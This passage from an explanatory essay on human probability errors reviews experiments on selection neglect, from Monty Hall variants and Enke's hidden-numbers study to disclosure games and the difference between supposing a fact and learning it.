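| Correct calculation, if the host chooses fairly | 80% | 1 | 40% | 3 |
| Naive conditioning | 67% | 56 | 25% | 23 |
| Repeating the prior probability | 60% | 26 | 10% | 24 |
| Treating both doors as equally likely | 50% | 14 | 50% | 23 |

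Most people made the better choice: 86% switched to B, and about two thirds declined to switch to C. But naive conditioning recommends the same choices, so only the probabilities reveal the mistake. The naive answer was the most common of the four when B stayed closed. Burns describes it as keeping the old ratio between the two doors because nothing has changed. (Burns counts 93 such answers, but the paper's own table of responses gives 79.)

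Some of the 56 people may not have calculated anything. When C stayed closed, 34 people also answered about 67%, though no obvious calculation gives that answer. They may have half remembered the 2/3 from the standard puzzle.

The instructions also didn't say how the host chooses when the car is behind A. If he always opens C in that case, 67% is the correct answer for people who saw him open C. If he always opens B, 25% is correct for people who saw him open B. Each participant saw only one version, so no individual who gave the naive answer was inconsistent. But it would be odd if so many people in each group had assumed that the host preferred whichever door he happened to open. The 50 people who repeated the prior probability gave answers that are too low for any host who follows the stated rule, whichever door he prefers.

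### Numbers that stay off the screen

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, gave participants complete rules. At the University of Bonn, a computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. After a guess of "above", the computer showed all the remaining numbers above 100, adding lower ones only if needed to make up three. After a guess of "below", it did the reverse. Participants had to pass a test on these rules before starting, and they earned more for accurate estimates.

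In one task, someone who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. Both hidden numbers had to be below 100, so each had an expected value of 70, and the best estimate was (520 + 140)/6, or 110. Someone who conditioned only on the four visible numbers would count each hidden number as 100 and answer 120. Someone who forgot the hidden numbers would average the visible ones and answer 130.

The mean answer was about 119. A control group received the same information but saw a 70 or a 130 on the screen in place of each hidden number, and its mean answer was about 110. So people could do the arithmetic when they could see all six numbers.

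Participants differed widely, although the mean of 119 suggests that people conditioned naively. Enke scored each estimate from 0, for the correct answer, to 1, for the average of the visible numbers. Across three versions of the experiment with 224 participants, 60% fitted one of these two extremes best. Among the 53% who were consistent enough to have a stable type, 87% were at one extreme or the other. The inconsistent participants also erred towards the visible average, with a mean score of 0.35.

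In another version, 75 people saw four of eight numbers, chosen at random. Because the choice was random, each hidden number should count as 100 whether or not people take the selection into account. Many people still averaged only the numbers they could see, and their scores were statistically indistinguishable from those in the main experiment. Their mistake is therefore broader than confusing E with E\*, since they forgot the hidden numbers even when naive conditioning would have given the right answer.

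Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, also found that people strongly neglected selection in a game where they learned about investments from other people's results. The error was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated, presumably because sophisticated investors avoid bad projects and so leave fewer failures to see.

### Reading a sender's silence

In Enke's experiment a computer followed a fixed rule, but in many real cases the sender wants to influence the receiver. Suppose a seller knows that a product's quality is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, all equally likely, and can prove the number or stay silent. If buyers read silence as the average, 3, sellers with a 4 or a 5 will disclose it. Silence then means 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so sellers with a 3 will disclose too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until buyers read silence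 as a 1.

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested whether people notice the difference, using a simple game between a sender and a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they received repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would respond were accurate on average, so those who withheld bad news were responding sensibly to the receivers they expected.

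Feedback did not help in Enke's experiment, where people first solved six similar tasks and were told the true average after every two. People may find it easier to learn that silent senders usually have bad news than to realize from a few disappointing scores that they have forgotten some numbers.

Newer experiments give mixed results. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders could disclose several attributes separately. Senders expected receivers to become more suspicious about undisclosed attributes, particularly when only one attribute was disclosed, but receivers did not. Koch, Penczynski and Zhang (2025), in *Adaptive Skepticism in the Face of Uncertainty*, made buyers uncertain about how much verifiable information was available to disclose. Buyers adjusted quite well and, if anything, became more sceptical.

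*When Public Signals Backfire* adds a public signal correlated with what the sender knows. As the signal became more favourable, senders disclosed less. When they disclosed nothing, receivers moved their guesses towards the signal. Some movement is reasonable, since the signal is evidence. But a favourable signal also gives senders a reason to withhold bad news, and receivers can end up less well informed than without the signal.

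A sender can also mislead by choosing which evidence to show. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) studied senders who picked verifiable evidence from a larger pool. The results confirmed the theory's main qualitative predictions. People therefore respond to how others select information, though in several of these experiments they respond too little.

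### Supposing a fact and learning it

In *Updating*, Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012) tested a different part of the Bayesian account. If someone conditions on E, the probability they give H after learning E should equal the probability they gave H earlier when supposing E. Their three experiments compared people who learned a fact with people who supposed it.

The first two experiments used decks of 20 cards, each showing a dog or a duck and coloured green or yellow. A student looked through a deck, shuffled it and drew one card face down. In the learning group, the experimenter uncovered either the animal or the colour, chosen at random, and asked about the other. In the supposing group, the card stayed face down and the experimenter asked, for example, how likely a dog was, supposing that the card was green. Each experiment had 20 pairs of students who answered matching questions.

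Learners were more accurate, with an average error of 0.09 in the first experiment and 0.13 in the second, compared with 0.16 and 0.21 for supposers. Both groups' answers averaged about 0.5, but they would have done so even if one group had ignored the card, because the experimenter chose at random which animal or colour to ask about.

The third experiment is the best evidence that supposing a fact changes people's judgments less than learning it. Sixty students judged whether Bill Clinton had won or lost particular states in the 1992 presidential election. One group first saw the real result for another state, a second group supposed that result, and a control group had no other state to consider. Their average probabilities that the state had gone the way the question asked about were 0.64, 0.53 and 0.51, respectively. Supposing a result had almost no effect. But some of the gap between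 the first two groups may come from extra evidence, because each student in the first group had seen five real results by the end of five rounds, while those in the second had seen none.

The contrast between supposing and learning differs from the contrast between E and E\*. Zhao and colleagues kept the fact the same and varied whether people supposed or learned it. Replacing E with E\* changes the proposition, and people can suppose E\* too. For example, before Eve draws a coin, Adam can suppose that she will show him a head.

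If Eve tosses the coin fairly, Adam should answer 1/3 when he supposes that the coin has at least one head, but 1/2 after she shows him a head. His two answers should therefore differ, and someone who answered 1/3 both times would appear consistent but be making Hutchison's mistake.

No such gap is justified with the cards, because the experimenter chose at random which half to uncover. Coarsening at random therefore held, and E and E\* supported the same answer. The experiments suggest, as Zhao and colleagues propose, that people find it hard to foresee what they would believe after learning a fact. They cannot show whether people notice how a fact reached them. To test that, an experimenter could uncover the colour only when the card shows a dog, tell both groups about this rule, and see whether learners who see green become certain that the card shows a dog.

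### Misreading, inattention or difficulty

Mueser and Granberg (1999), in *The Monty Hall Dilemma Revisited*, defend people who stay with their first door. The usual wording leaves out the rule the host follows, so people have to rely on experience. A host who knows where the car is and may not want to lose it looks like an opponent, and staying is the best response to an opponent who can choose whether to offer a switch.

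This is a fair defence of many readers of *Parade*, but it does not explain the errors that remain when the rule is clear. Mueser and Granberg themselves describe a study of the three prisoners problem by Ichikawa and Takeichi. The study either specified how the warden chose a name or asked people to specify it, and beliefs about whom the warden favoured did not explain people's answers. Enke's participants had passed a test on the rules, so they were even less likely to have misread them.

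They could also do most of the necessary arithmetic. Almost 80% of those asked correctly gave the average of ten numbers known to be above 100, or below it. Enke then added an on-screen reminder to pay attention to the numbers people could not see. The median score fell from 0.5 to 0.1 and the mean from 0.5 to 0.3. The reminder did not explain how to correct for selection, so many people must have forgotten that there was anything to correct. The remaining mean of 0.3 suggests that others remembered but still could not make the correction.

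Making the visible numbers harder to average had the opposite effect. In two versions, every hidden number was a 70 if the first number was above 100. The visible high numbers were all 130 in one version and a mixture such as 150, 104, 148 and 114 in the other. The hidden numbers were equally easy to work out in both, but people neglected them more with the mixture. Enke concludes that the arithmetic distracted people from thinking about what was missing.

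People who know how an observation was produced may still not see that this matters. In *Likelihood neglect bias and the mental simulations approach*, Wilcox (2024) found that people sometimes failed to treat the host's action as evidence, even when they knew he was more likely to open a particular door if the car was behind the other unchosen one.

Training people in a simple counting method greatly improved their answers to the Monty Hall problem. They imagine 30 games, work out how often the host would open each door, and count only the games in which he opens the door they saw him open. The method also improved answers to a modified version of the puzzle, where two popular explanations of the original did not help. Unlike those explanations, it can account for a host who chooses doors differently.
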